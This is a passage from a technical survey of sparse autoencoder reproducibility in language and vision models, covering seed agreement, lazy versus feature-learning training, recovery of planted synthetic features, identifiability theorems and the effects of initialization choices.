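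Reconstruction improves much faster than agreement between runs. In the small transformer that Liu studied in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, the loss levelled off by epoch 20, but agreement rose for more than 1,000 epochs. The average best-match cosine finally reached 0.73, which is 2.44 times the chance level of about 0.30. The chance level is this high because the activations have only 128 dimensions.

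On layer 21 of Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, Liu reports agreement of 4.3 to 4.7 times chance for a range of dictionary sizes, given enough training, compared with 2.44 for the small transformer. The chance level for Pythia is only about 0.10 to 0.12, so the cosines are roughly 0.4 to 0.6. The highest possible multiple is one divided by the chance level, or about 3.3 for the small transformer and 8 to 10 for Pythia. Multiples of chance are therefore useful for ruling out chance, but not for comparing models of different widths.

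*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more extreme case, in which reconstruction seemed to have converged in short runs on a stored set of activations while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the chance level. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement about when latents fire and what they do improved more slowly. Matching decoder directions can therefore overstate how similarly two SAEs behave.

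A high score early in training can also be an artifact of resampling, a step in many training recipes that periodically gives dead latents new weights. In Liu's experiments, resampling raised the average best-match cosine to 0.888 at epoch 10, but the average then fell below that of runs without resampling. The early rise probably occurs because some recipes point the new weights at inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. If both runs reconstruct the same inputs badly, they receive nearly the same directions without having learned them.

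Longer training does not seem to make runs agree completely. Gerasimov and colleagues varied training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell, then levelled off at about 8%, while the share of stable latents kept rising slowly.

Theory guarantees full agreement only under very strong conditions. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem about sparse codes in which exactly $k$ latents are active. If two dictionaries both reconstruct the data perfectly, and neither can produce the same output from two different sparse codes, they must be identical apart from the order and scale of their columns. But the data must include a particular set of

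$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

examples. For the SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and 20 active, this comes to about $10^{133}$ examples, and they had 500 million tokens. They accordingly treat agreement on real activations as an empirical finding, not as something the theorem guarantees.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove that the dictionaries of two SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge as the data grow, provided that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions contain the same directions. The second condition is close to what experiments with different seeds are meant to test. Paulo and Belrose doubt that training meets these conditions, because the loss is not convex and has many local optima.

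### Why the published figures differ

The headline results range from 30% to more than 0.8, but they measure different things.

| Comparison | Activations | Latents | Training tokens | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, layer 6, feedforward output | 32,768 | 8 billion | Encoder and decoder cosine at least 0.7, same partner | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feedforward output | 131,072 | not given | Same | 30% |
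| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7, residual stream | 16,384 | 1 billion | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 | about 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 8, residual stream | 16,384 | 0.5 billion | Average decoder cosine, one-to-one | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, residual stream | 65,536 | 0.5 billion | Same | 0.79 |

All five rows are for TopK SAEs. The last two results are average cosines, not shares of latents. An average of 0.8 could mean that every latent has a fairly good match, or that most have excellent matches and the rest have none. Song and colleagues tried several settings for each kind of SAE and reported the one with the highest agreement. Their figures therefore show what is achievable more than what is typical.

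A small change in the matching rule can greatly change the share of latents that count as matched. Ghosh and colleagues compared two BatchTopK SAEs trained on activations from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, one on 50 million tokens and the other on 500 million. Under the strict rule with a threshold of 0.7, the two shared 18% of their latents. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised this to 49%, and lowering it to 0.3 raised it to 73%. Requiring the encoder vectors to match too lowers the count, which probably accounts for part of the gap between 42% and 75%.

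The effect of dictionary size on agreement between runs depends on the model and the layer. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same trend at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where the share of stable latents fell from 56% to 48% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, but at layer 4 of GPT-2 the share rose from 34% to 39%.

Larger dictionaries can agree less across runs, partly because they have spare capacity. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data with only 80 true features. The best 80 latents matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreement between whole dictionaries was only 0.77. The extra latents had no remaining true features to match, so they differed from run to run.

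Agreement usually falls as L0, the number of latents active per input, rises. In GPT-2, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 lowered the share of stable latents from 62% to 50% and raised the share of unstable ones from 5% to 12%. Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend in Pythia. Song and colleagues found that the best $k$ was 20 for Pythia, the lowest they tried, but 80 for Gemma.

The studies disagree most about whether older ReLU SAEs are more reproducible than TopK ones. The table gives Gerasimov and colleagues' share of stable latents at an L0 of about 60, and Song and colleagues' average cosine at the settings they selected.

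| SAE type | GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | Pythia-160M (Song and colleagues) | Gemma-2-2B (Song and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| TopK | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| JumpReLU | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement among ReLU SAEs than among TopK ones on GPT-2. Dead latents probably explain much of the conflict. Song and colleagues found many dead latents in their ReLU SAEs, and the most common cosine between matched latents was close to zero. If the live latents matched at 0.9, about half the dictionary would have to be dead to bring the average down to 0.47. Gerasimov and colleagues train with an extra loss term that revives dead latents. Their ReLU SAEs agreed more than their TopK SAEs but explained less of the variance (83% versus 89%).

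### Dictionaries that started from the same seed

This reasoning requires the runs to start from different weights. Two SAEs with the same starting weights can match because neither has moved far. If two columns start at the same point and turn by 30 degrees in unrelated directions, their cosine is still about $0.87 \times 0.87 = 0.75$. That would count as a match under the usual rule, although the columns have learned nothing in common.

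Paulo and Belrose learned from the interpretability team at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used collection, started from the same random seed. Other researchers had matched Gemma Scope latents across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 and found many close pairs. Paulo and Belrose think those results probably depend on the shared seed. Some of the matches may well be real, because neighbouring layers have similar residual streams. One check would be to count how many matched pairs have the same index in both SAEs. If two SAEs with 16,384 latents started independently, a matched pair would have the same index by chance only once in 16,384 cases.

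Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a strict match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 5 million tokens. When the SAE's output replaced the activation, the share of its performance that the language model kept was only 0.007 lower than with the reference, averaged over several BatchTopK SAEs.

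They also list three example pairs of matched latents from a ReLU SAE. In two of the three pairs, the latent has the same number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). If the runs had started independently, the chance of at least two such coincidences would be about one in 90 million, so the runs almost certainly began from the same weights. If so, the experiment measures how closely a short run approximates a long one from the same start, not how well different seeds agree.

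A shared initialization would explain another of their results. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings gave 67% of latents the same partner, although only 2% passed the strict test. Two columns that started out identical may still be each other's closest match even though they don't yet represent the same thing.

It would also provide evidence about how far the decoder columns moved. The average cosine between matched decoder directions was 0.454, an angle of about 63 degrees. If two columns start together and end 63 degrees apart, at least one of them must have turned by more than 30 degrees. Pairing the columns by number instead of by best match could only lower the average cosine. The model, layer and type of SAE are the same as in the running example.

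It is less clear whether the additional data or the additional training steps made the difference. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of steps fixed, but they also use each activation only once, in batches of 2,048. That would give the smallest run about 2,400 steps and the reference about 244,000.

### What agreement implies about laziness

Korznikov and colleagues measured how far decoder columns had moved during only the first tenth of one run. Agreement between seeds puts a lower limit on how far the columns move by the end of training. This is an inference from the published figures, and it assumes that the runs have independent, isotropic starts.

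Let $a$ be a decoder column at the end of one run, $a^0$ its starting direction, and $b$ its match in a second run. The second run doesn't depend on the starting weights of the first, so $b$ is unrelated to $a^0$, and the angle between them is close to 90 degrees. Angles obey the triangle inequality, so

$$\angle(a, a^0) \;\geq\; \angle(a^0, b) - \angle(a, b).$$

If two matched columns $a$ and $b$ have a cosine of 0.7, the angle between them is 46 degrees. Since the initial column $a^0$ is nearly perpendicular to $b$, $a$ must have turned by about 44 degrees or more during training. Even if $a^0$ and $b$ were the closest of all possible pairs between two dictionaries of 65,536 columns in 2,304 dimensions, the angle between them would be about 82 degrees, and $a$ would still have turned by at least 36 degrees.

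In a 16,384-latent TopK SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 56% of latents had a match of this quality in nearly all the other runs. At least half of the columns must therefore have turned by roughly 40 degrees or more, whereas the soft-frozen decoder limits the turn to 37 degrees.

Song and colleagues provide an even closer comparison with the SAE whose movement Korznikov and colleagues measured. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on the same layer of the same model, also for 500 million tokens, with 65,536 latents instead of 73,728. The average matched cosine was 0.74, and a column with a match at that level has typically turned by at least 48 degrees. The comparison is imperfect because Song and colleagues used an L0 of 40 instead of 160 and had only two seeds. Still, this result is hard to reconcile with the claim that columns stay close to their random start throughout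 training.

The encoder vectors of at least some latents also move during training. Paulo and Belrose's strict rule requires a latent's encoder and decoder vectors to both match across runs, and 30% of the latents in Llama 3 8B passed it. For those latents, both vectors must have turned by about 40 degrees or more.

All of this is consistent with small movement early in training. Columns may stay near their starting directions while most of the error disappears, and only later turn toward directions that the data determine, as in the runs that begin lazy and turn rich. A lazy start would produce good reconstruction with decoder agreement at chance level. But so would runs that each moved a long way toward a different solution, so this result does not establish that early training is lazy.

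Low agreement at the end of training is ambiguous for the same reason. The 70% of latents that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B do not share may include some that stayed close to their starting weights, some that split a common subspace differently, and some that learned a real pattern that the other run did not. Comparing each latent with its starting weights would identify the first group, but training with more seeds could not.

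High agreement shows that a direction comes from the data and the objective, but not that the language model uses it. Two runs could both learn the direction in which activations vary most, or both merge the same two concepts into one latent. Agreement is a useful guide in synthetic tests, where researchers know the true features. Across the synthetic tests in *Beyond SAEs* (2026), it had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary.

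## Recovery of known features in synthetic data

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, but researchers can make synthetic data whose features they know. They choose a set of directions to serve as features and build artificial activations from sparse sums of them. They then train an SAE on these activations and check how many of the planted features appear in its dictionary. Random starting directions match planted features only at the chance level, so any much closer match must come from training.

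Recovery depends heavily on the type of SAE. In one experiment, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of 3,200 planted features, while a BatchTopK SAE recovered three. Lazy training could explain the BatchTopK failure, but so could several other faults, and the experiment did not include the measurement needed to distinguish them.

### An experiment with 3,200 planted features

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as features. They built each artificial activation by switching every feature on or off independently, giving the active ones varying positive strengths and adding them up. About 20 features were active at a time. In one version of the data, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, frequencies ranged from 6% down to about three in a million, to imitate the long tail of rare features in real models.

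The experiment used four types of SAE (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka), each trained with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. The Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the activation from smaller, nested parts of its dictionary. The threshold for recovery was a cosine similarity of 0.8.

| SAE type | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
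| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three failing SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance. With long-tailed frequencies, all four SAEs explained about 71%, and nearly all the features they recovered were frequent ones. If SAEs recovered features strictly in order of frequency, recovering 8% of features would cover about 55% of all activity, and recovering 43%, as TopK did, would cover about 99%. TopK's 43% therefore understates how much of the activity its recovered features account for.

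The 67% explained variance is a worse result than it sounds. With 20 of 3,200 latents active in 100 dimensions, the chance calculation for random dictionaries gives 62%, and trained encoders usually exceed it when so many latents are active per dimension. An SAE with a frozen random decoder might have scored as well as the three that failed, but Korznikov and colleagues do not report one for these data.

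A match in direction also does not establish when a latent fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes latents that never fire for a planted feature, even though their decoder directions can be used to steer it precisely.

### Whether the failures show laziness

With equal feature frequencies, the BatchTopK SAE reconstructed about as well as a random dictionary and recovered almost nothing. A lazy SAE would do this, but so would one whose columns had all moved far from their initial directions to wrong ones. Korznikov and colleagues measured how far columns moved only for a JumpReLU SAE on real activations, not for any of the synthetic runs.

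The TopK result shows that dictionary learning need not be lazy in this setting. The closest of 3,200 random directions to a given feature has a cosine of about 0.34 with it, an angle of 70 degrees. Recovery requires a column to end within 37 degrees of the feature, so even the closest column must turn by at least 33 degrees. Even BatchTopK's three matches cannot be due to chance, because the expected number of such close pairs between two random sets of 3,200 directions is less than one in a million.

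Crowding is a more likely cause. Suppose an SAE already had the correct dictionary and its encoder copied it. A feature present with strength 1 would give a reading of about 1, plus or minus 0.44 from the other 19 active features. The 3,180 absent features would give readings with a typical size of 0.45, and about 40 of these would exceed 1. Only about a third of the 20 largest readings would belong to features that are present. By a rough extension of the chance calculation, this SAE would explain about 70% of the variance, compared with a little over 60% for a random dictionary. The loss therefore pushes only weakly toward the planted directions, at least until the encoder improves.

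Crowding cannot be the whole explanation, since TopK succeeded on the same data. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit of 20 latents on every input, which allows fewer alternative solutions. BatchTopK limits only the average number of latents per input. They also note that TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen variants remained competitive.

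However, a soft limit does not always cause failure. Tang and colleagues planted 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, with about 10 active at a time, and trained SAEs with 16,000 latents. They counted a feature as recovered if an encoder vector matched it at 0.95 or higher. TopK recovered 84.9% and BatchTopK 84.8%, so soft sparsity may be harmful mainly when features are crowded. JumpReLU recovered none, and its average best match was 0.24, not far above a chance level of about 0.16. This result is consistent with a lazy encoder, although a badly tuned sparsity penalty could also explain it.

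Too little training is a plausible explanation for poor recovery of the rarest features, which appear about once in 300,000 inputs and so are learned slowly. It is less convincing when all features are equally frequent, because each then appears once in 160 inputs. Even so, recovery might keep improving long after the loss levels off, as agreement between seeds does. Korznikov and colleagues do not report how recovery changed during training. Plotting recovery alongside each column's cosine with its starting direction would distinguish columns that never moved from those that moved to a wrong direction.

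### Correlated and hierarchical features

Synthetic data with independent features is unrealistic. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark with 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions and about 34 features active at a time. Some features tend to occur together. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when its parent, "dog", is active, and no two children of the same parent are active at once.

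Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAE types on this benchmark. The table gives explained variance and the average best cosine similarity between planted and learned directions.

| SAE type | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Average cosine, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Average cosine, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
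| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

All the cosines are well above the chance level of about 0.16, so every type learned something about the planted directions. TopK again did best. The figures are hard to interpret further because Korznikov and colleagues do not state the dictionary size for this test or whether they averaged over planted or learned directions. A dictionary with 4,096 latents, the size Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend, could match at most a quarter of the planted features.

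The ranking is also uncertain. The Matryoshka type is the worst in the table, but it recovered features best when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples, even though it reconstructed poorly. They also found that matching pursuit reconstructed well by exploiting the overlaps between planted features without learning them. A better search through the dictionary can therefore improve reconstruction even when the dictionary is no better.

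### When the data determine the dictionary

Training can recover a dictionary reliably only if the data determine it. A dictionary is identifiable if every other dictionary that explains the data under the same sparsity rules has the same vectors, apart from their order and length. Some identifiability theorems do not apply to SAEs. Shi and colleagues point out that one well-known result for linear representations assumes as many features as dimensions, which rules out superposition.

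Other theorems allow more features than dimensions but place strict limits on them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery, up to reordering and extra latents that stay at zero. According to Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, the proof requires extreme sparsity and that no two features have a positive dot product. At most $2n$ directions in $n$ dimensions can meet the dot-product condition, so 100 dimensions allow at most 200 features.

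Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, use conditions that suit superposition better:

- Each input contains at most a small, fixed number of features, all with positive strengths.
- A feature is reasonably strong, on average, when it is present.
- Features rarely occur together. Of the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature must be well below $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of features.
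- The feature directions are nearly perpendicular.

The paper proves that any other dictionary meeting these conditions contains approximately the same directions, except that it may split a feature into several. In its simulations with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as the share of joint occurrences approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%.

For 3,200 features, the limit is 1.8%. The equal-frequency data are below it, at 0.6%, but in the long-tailed data the most frequent feature is active on about 6% of the inputs where any other given feature is active. In SynthSAEBench, a parent is active whenever one of its children is. The 100-dimensional experiment also violates the last condition because its features are crowded, with a typical feature having a cosine of about 0.34 with its nearest neighbour. These conditions are sufficient but, as TopK's success with equal frequencies suggests,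 not necessary.

### Guarantees that depend on the start

Even if the data determine the dictionary, training may not find it, because the loss is not convex. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2015) gives efficient algorithms with convergence proofs for dictionaries whose directions are nearly perpendicular. However, *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning* (Sulam, You and Zhu, 2020) classifies this convergence result as local, meaning it applies once the estimate is already close to the true dictionary.

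Rangamani and colleagues' theorem about ReLU autoencoders assumes that each column starts within a distance of $1/k^2$ of its feature, ignoring constants, where $k$ is the number of active features. With 20 active features, this distance is 1/400, an angle of about 0.14 degrees. In the synthetic experiment, the closest random starting direction is 70 degrees away.

Chen and colleagues prove recovery from random weights, for a simplified SAE whose latents each use one vector for both encoding and decoding. The argument has three steps:

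1. The SAE is so wide that for every feature, some latent happens to start with an unusually large overlap with it, and only a weak overlap with every other feature. This takes more than about $N^3$ latents.
2. A fixed negative offset keeps this latent off on most inputs, so it fires mainly on those that contain the feature it favours.
3. Each update turns the latent toward the inputs on which it fires. Its overlap with the feature grows, and after a fixed number of steps the two are almost perfectly aligned.

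This is feature learning, although it depends on a favorable random initialization. The initial weights determine which latent learns a feature, but the direction it learns comes from the data. Two runs could therefore end with the same dictionary, with the latents in a different order.

The required width is enormous. If $s$ features of equal strength are active on each input, and each latent fires on a share $p$ of inputs, the theorem needs roughly

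$$m \geq N\left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{s}.$$

For the equal-frequency data, with $N = 3{,}200$, $s = 20$ and $p = 0.00625$, the formula requires more than $10^{47}$ latents. Much smaller SAEs work in practice. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues with 384 features, three of them active at a time, the formula requires 384 million latents, but they needed at most three latents per feature.

They attribute the difference to a simplification in the proof, which scales down the SAE's output so far that the latents do not affect one another. In an ordinary SAE, once one latent has learned a feature, the reconstruction includes it, so the remaining error no longer pulls other latents toward that feature and they can learn something else. A latent may therefore need a much less favorable initialization than the one assumed in the proof.

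### Solutions that trap training

Unless the initialization is favorable, training can settle on a solution that mixes features. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which never occur together. The SAE has two latents, and only the one with the larger value can fire. Suppose latent 1 has encoder vector $(1,1)$ and decoder vector $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, while latent 2 is dead. Latent 1 fires with strength 1 on either feature, so the SAE returns $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ both times, with a squared error of $\tfrac12$ for each feature.

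No small change improves this solution. With this encoder, the best decoder vector is the average of the two features, and with this decoder, the best strength for both features is 1. Latent 2 is dead and receives no gradient, so unless something revives it, training cannot reach the correct solution, which has one latent for each feature and no error.

Tang and colleagues call this a spurious partial minimum, because neither half of the SAE can improve while the other stays fixed. They prove that such solutions are common. Whenever an encoder can divide the features among the latents so that at least one latent gets two or more, there is a partial minimum with that division and a loss above zero. The proof uses their approximation that features appear one at a time.

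An SAE stuck in this way is not necessarily lazy. If latent 1 started near $(1,0)$, it turned about 45 degrees before stopping at the wrong direction.

### What an optimal dictionary looks like

The dictionary that minimizes the training loss may not contain the planted features, so better optimization would not always recover them. Dorrell derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must satisfy when the loss combines squared error with an L1 penalty and the latents can take any non-negative values, not only those an encoder can compute.

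As a result, no latent in an optimal dictionary fires only on inputs where another particular latent also fires. A dictionary with one latent for "dog" and another for "labrador" violates this rule, since every labrador is a dog. The loss falls if the "labrador" latent represents labradors by itself and the "dog" latent fires only on other dogs. Neither latent then represents "dog" as a whole. Interpretability researchers have observed the same pattern in real SAEs and call it feature absorption.

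An SAE that misses a planted parent feature in SynthSAEBench may still have trained well, because a dictionary with separate parent and child latents is not optimal under this loss. However, Dorrell's conditions do not strictly cover TopK or BatchTopK, which have no L1 penalty.

Dorrell also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of text the SAE was trained on. Violations appeared when it processed French, German or code. The latents had therefore adapted to their training data, which is further evidence against a purely random dictionary, but the test does not show that they match the model's own features.

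### Two effects of a wider dictionary

Extra latents can help an SAE find planted features. Sulam and colleagues planted 70 directions in 50 dimensions, with three active at a time, and trained dictionaries of 70 to 500 directions on 300 samples. Up to a point, larger dictionaries contained closer matches to the planted directions, even though 70 directions would have been enough. Beyond that point, they began to overfit and recovery worsened, but more training data reduced the problem.

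One reason may be that a larger dictionary has more random starting directions, so one is more likely to lie near any given feature. This advantage grows very slowly with dictionary size. By the formula for the chance level, doubling the cosine between a feature and its closest starting direction requires raising the number of latents to the fourth power. The example SAE, which has 73,728 latents, would need about $3 \times 10^{19}$ to go from a cosine of about 0.1 to 0.2. Spare latents may help more by picking up features that other latents have missed or merged.

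With enough latents, the dictionary problem has no bad local minima. Dorrell shows that for $N$ data points, it can be rewritten as a convex problem if there are at least $N(N+1)/2$ latents. But the best solution can then have a separate latent for every data point, which is as uninformative as the infinitely wide SAE that Gao and colleagues describe. The L1 penalty favours this solution because reconstructing a data point with one latent aligned to it incurs a smaller penalty than combining two latents.

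Long before that limit, extra latents create more ways to reconstruct the same data. Tang and colleagues show that when there are more latents than features, the equations for zero loss have many solutions, and some contain none of the planted features. Suppose the activation is $t\,v$, where $v$ is a unit vector. One latent pointing along $v$ can reconstruct it exactly. So can two latents that point along

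$$\frac{v+u}{\sqrt2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{v-u}{\sqrt2},$$

where $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $v$. Each fires with strength $t/\sqrt2$, and their $u$ parts cancel. Every choice of $u$ gives a different pair of latents, and a TopK loss has no preference among them if both fit within the limit on active latents.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found this in real models. In GPT-2, 97% of the variance in the middle layer lies along a single direction, and TopK SAEs reconstruct it with dozens of partly aligned latents that differ from seed to seed. Among the 50 latents whose removal most harms the model's predictions, only 6.4% had a match in another run. Adding a small penalty on the latent values, which is $\sqrt2$ times as large for the two-latent solution as for the single latent, raised this figure to 94.9% and changed reconstruction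 error and L0 by less than 1%.

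## Training choices that change the influence of the starting weights

Delisle and Tan's penalty raised agreement between seeds by settling a choice that the loss had left open. Researchers have tried many other changes to training for the same purpose. Some raise agreement by helping training move latents toward directions that the data determine, which makes the dictionary more accurate. Others raise it only by limiting how much the runs can differ, so the runs may all learn the same wrong dictionary.

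### Agreement between runs that share a start

The table gives the average best-match cosine between the dictionaries of two SAEs in three idealized cases, assuming isotropic random starts. Both SAEs are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and have 73,728 latents.

| What training does | Same starting weights | Independent starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| No column moves | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Every column turns 37 degrees in an unrelated direction | 0.64 | 0.09 |
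| Every column reaches a direction fixed by the data | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Two dictionaries trained from the same starting weights will agree perfectly if training leaves the weights unchanged, and also if training fully determines them, so their agreement is not evidence of learning. Using independent starting weights distinguishes the two cases, because the dictionaries would then agree perfectly only in the second.

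Runs with different seeds do not always have independent starting weights. Some experiments, including those of Gerasimov and colleagues, fix the order of the training tokens. If the SAEs in such an experiment took their starting weights from the first training tokens, every run would begin with the same dictionary.

Several controls help to tell learning from a shared start:

- Match the two dictionaries before training. Any agreement at that point comes from the start.
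- Compare each latent with its own starting vectors. If a latent has a close match in the other run but has not moved, the match says nothing about training.
- Keep the shared start, but train both SAEs on random noise with the same covariance as the activations. Agreement that survives cannot come from sparse features.
- Plant known features in synthetic data. This is the only control in the list that measures accuracy.

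### Starts taken from the decoder, the data or earlier runs

Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the decoder's transpose, which reduced dead latents and reconstruction error. If the encoder and decoder started with unrelated random weights, the latents active on a token would add directions unrelated to that token's activation, and the reconstruction would explain almost none of the variance. With matched weights at the right scale, it would explain about 41% for Gemma before any training. There appears to be no published test of whether matched initialization makes the final dictionary more accurate or more repeatable. Matching might even tie latents more closely to their random starting directions, since those directions already reduce the error.

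Stevens recommends initializing latents with a blend of real activations and random noise. This places them where activations concentrate, so they should be useful sooner. How random this start is depends on the relative lengths of the two parts as well as the suggested weight of 0.8 on the activation. If both parts have the same length, the blend has a cosine of 0.97 with its activation. But Stevens also rescales activations to an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, or 48 for Gemma, while a standard random starting vector has a length of about 1. Blending after that step would leave almost no noise, and runs would differ mainly in which activations they picked.

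However, an activation that is the sum of 20 perpendicular features of equal strength has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22, with each of them. That is above the chance level of 0.09 but far from a match. Rare features benefit least, because a feature active on one token in a million has only a 7% chance of being present in at least one of 73,728 randomly chosen activations. A data-based start therefore mostly helps with features that SAEs learn easily anyway.

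Starting a dictionary from activations also changes how to interpret agreement between runs. Activations for the same word lie close together, so two untrained dictionaries made from different activations would already match at well above 0.09. The argument that a matched column must have turned by about 40 degrees no longer applies, because it assumes that a column's starting direction is unrelated to the other run's dictionary.

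Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 from different seeds and pooled their decoder directions, skipping any with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool. They then initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 directions that had reappeared in the most runs and fine-tuned it on about 2 million tokens, compared with a billion for an ordinary run. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. An SAE initialized with the directions that had reappeared least did worse than a randomly initialized one trained for equally long.

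The starting weights have a large influence here, but they are no longer random. The source runs started independently, so the data probably determine the directions that keep reappearing. The new SAE's high stability is not additional evidence, because its directions were chosen for stability. A fair test would build two such SAEs from separate sets of source runs and compare them.

It is less clear whether the pooled SAE is more accurate. Its top-1 probing accuracy was 0.673, compared with 0.656 for an ordinary SAE, but by Chanin's estimates that gap is too small to interpret. Its AutoInterp score was 0.850, compared with 0.818. Choosing the most repeatable directions could also discard real features. In the synthetic data of Gerasimov and colleagues, it would first drop the planted features that shared a plane, because those features seldom reappeared. On GPT-2, tuning shifted some of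 the chosen latents toward less repeatable directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction.

### Constraints on the dictionary

An archetypal SAE, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, developed for vision models, builds every dictionary direction out of data. A clustering algorithm first reduces the activations to 32,000 cluster centres, the rows of a matrix $C$. The dictionary is then

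$$D = WC + \Lambda,$$

where each row of $W$ holds non-negative weights that add up to one, so each direction is a weighted average of centres. $\Lambda$ is a small correction of limited length. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but not $C$.

On DINOv2, an image model from Meta, the average matched cosine between runs was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK SAEs, and reconstruction was almost equally good. Part of the gain may come from a shared start. In the published pseudocode, $W$ begins as the identity matrix, so each latent starts as the centre with the same index, and runs that use the same centres begin with the same dictionary whatever the seed. Recomputing the centres for each run from a separate sample of images would remove this shared start. The learned directions also bunch together, with the strongest single axis holding about 17% of their total squared length, compared with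 under 1% for TopK. This raises the chance level for matching to perhaps 0.3, which is too little to explain 0.927.

Fel and colleagues also tested accuracy by checking whether dictionaries contain the directions that an image classifier's last layer uses to recognize each class. For ConvNeXt, another image model, the average cosine similarity between a class direction and its closest dictionary direction was 0.17 for a TopK SAE with 32,000 latents and up to 0.56 for an archetypal one. The chance level is about 0.10. This test compares a dictionary with the model instead of with another run, so a shared start cannot explain the result. A data-based start could, because the centre of a cluster of dog photographs may already point toward the classifier's direction for dogs. Scoring the archetypal SAE before training would show how much training added. The method may also not carry over to language,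 since Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from it on text activations.

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) puts the latents in a fixed order. The loss averages the reconstruction error over every prefix of the list (the first latent alone, the first two, and so on). A Matryoshka SAE does this for only a few prefixes. The most useful latents should then come first in every run. The usual measure of similarity between dictionaries ignores order, so ordering alone does not increase it, but the loss also favors some dictionaries over others that reconstruct equally well.

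In a test with 100 planted features in 80 dimensions, the ordered SAE was more accurate and more repeatable than an ordinary SAE. Its average cosine with the planted directions was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for the ordinary SAE, and agreement between its runs was 0.66, compared with 0.57. The ordinary runs matched one another better than they matched the planted directions, so they must have shared some errors. The ordered SAE had no clear accuracy advantage on other synthetic data with 32 features in 16 dimensions, where ordered, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs all scored about 0.9 when features were almost equally frequent. On Gemma-2-2B, the ordered SAE's early latents agreed better across seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but its dictionary as a whole agreed less.

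In the same paper, Wang and colleagues trained pairs of ordered SAEs on Pythia-70M, using a different large text collection for each member of a pair. When both members had the same starting weights, the average cosine similarity between matched latents was 0.8, and nearly every latent matched one at about the same position in the other list. Pairs with different starting weights agreed less. Wang and colleagues suspect that late latents barely updated, because they belong to few prefixes and get a weak training signal. The order of the latents had hardly changed from the untrained dictionaries, which supports this explanation. Much of the 0.8 may therefore come from the shared starting weights.

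### Making the sparse code unique

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and latent values, apart from order and sign. This definition requires repeatability but not accuracy. They argue that accuracy requires repeatability, and that without knowing the true features one can test only repeatability.

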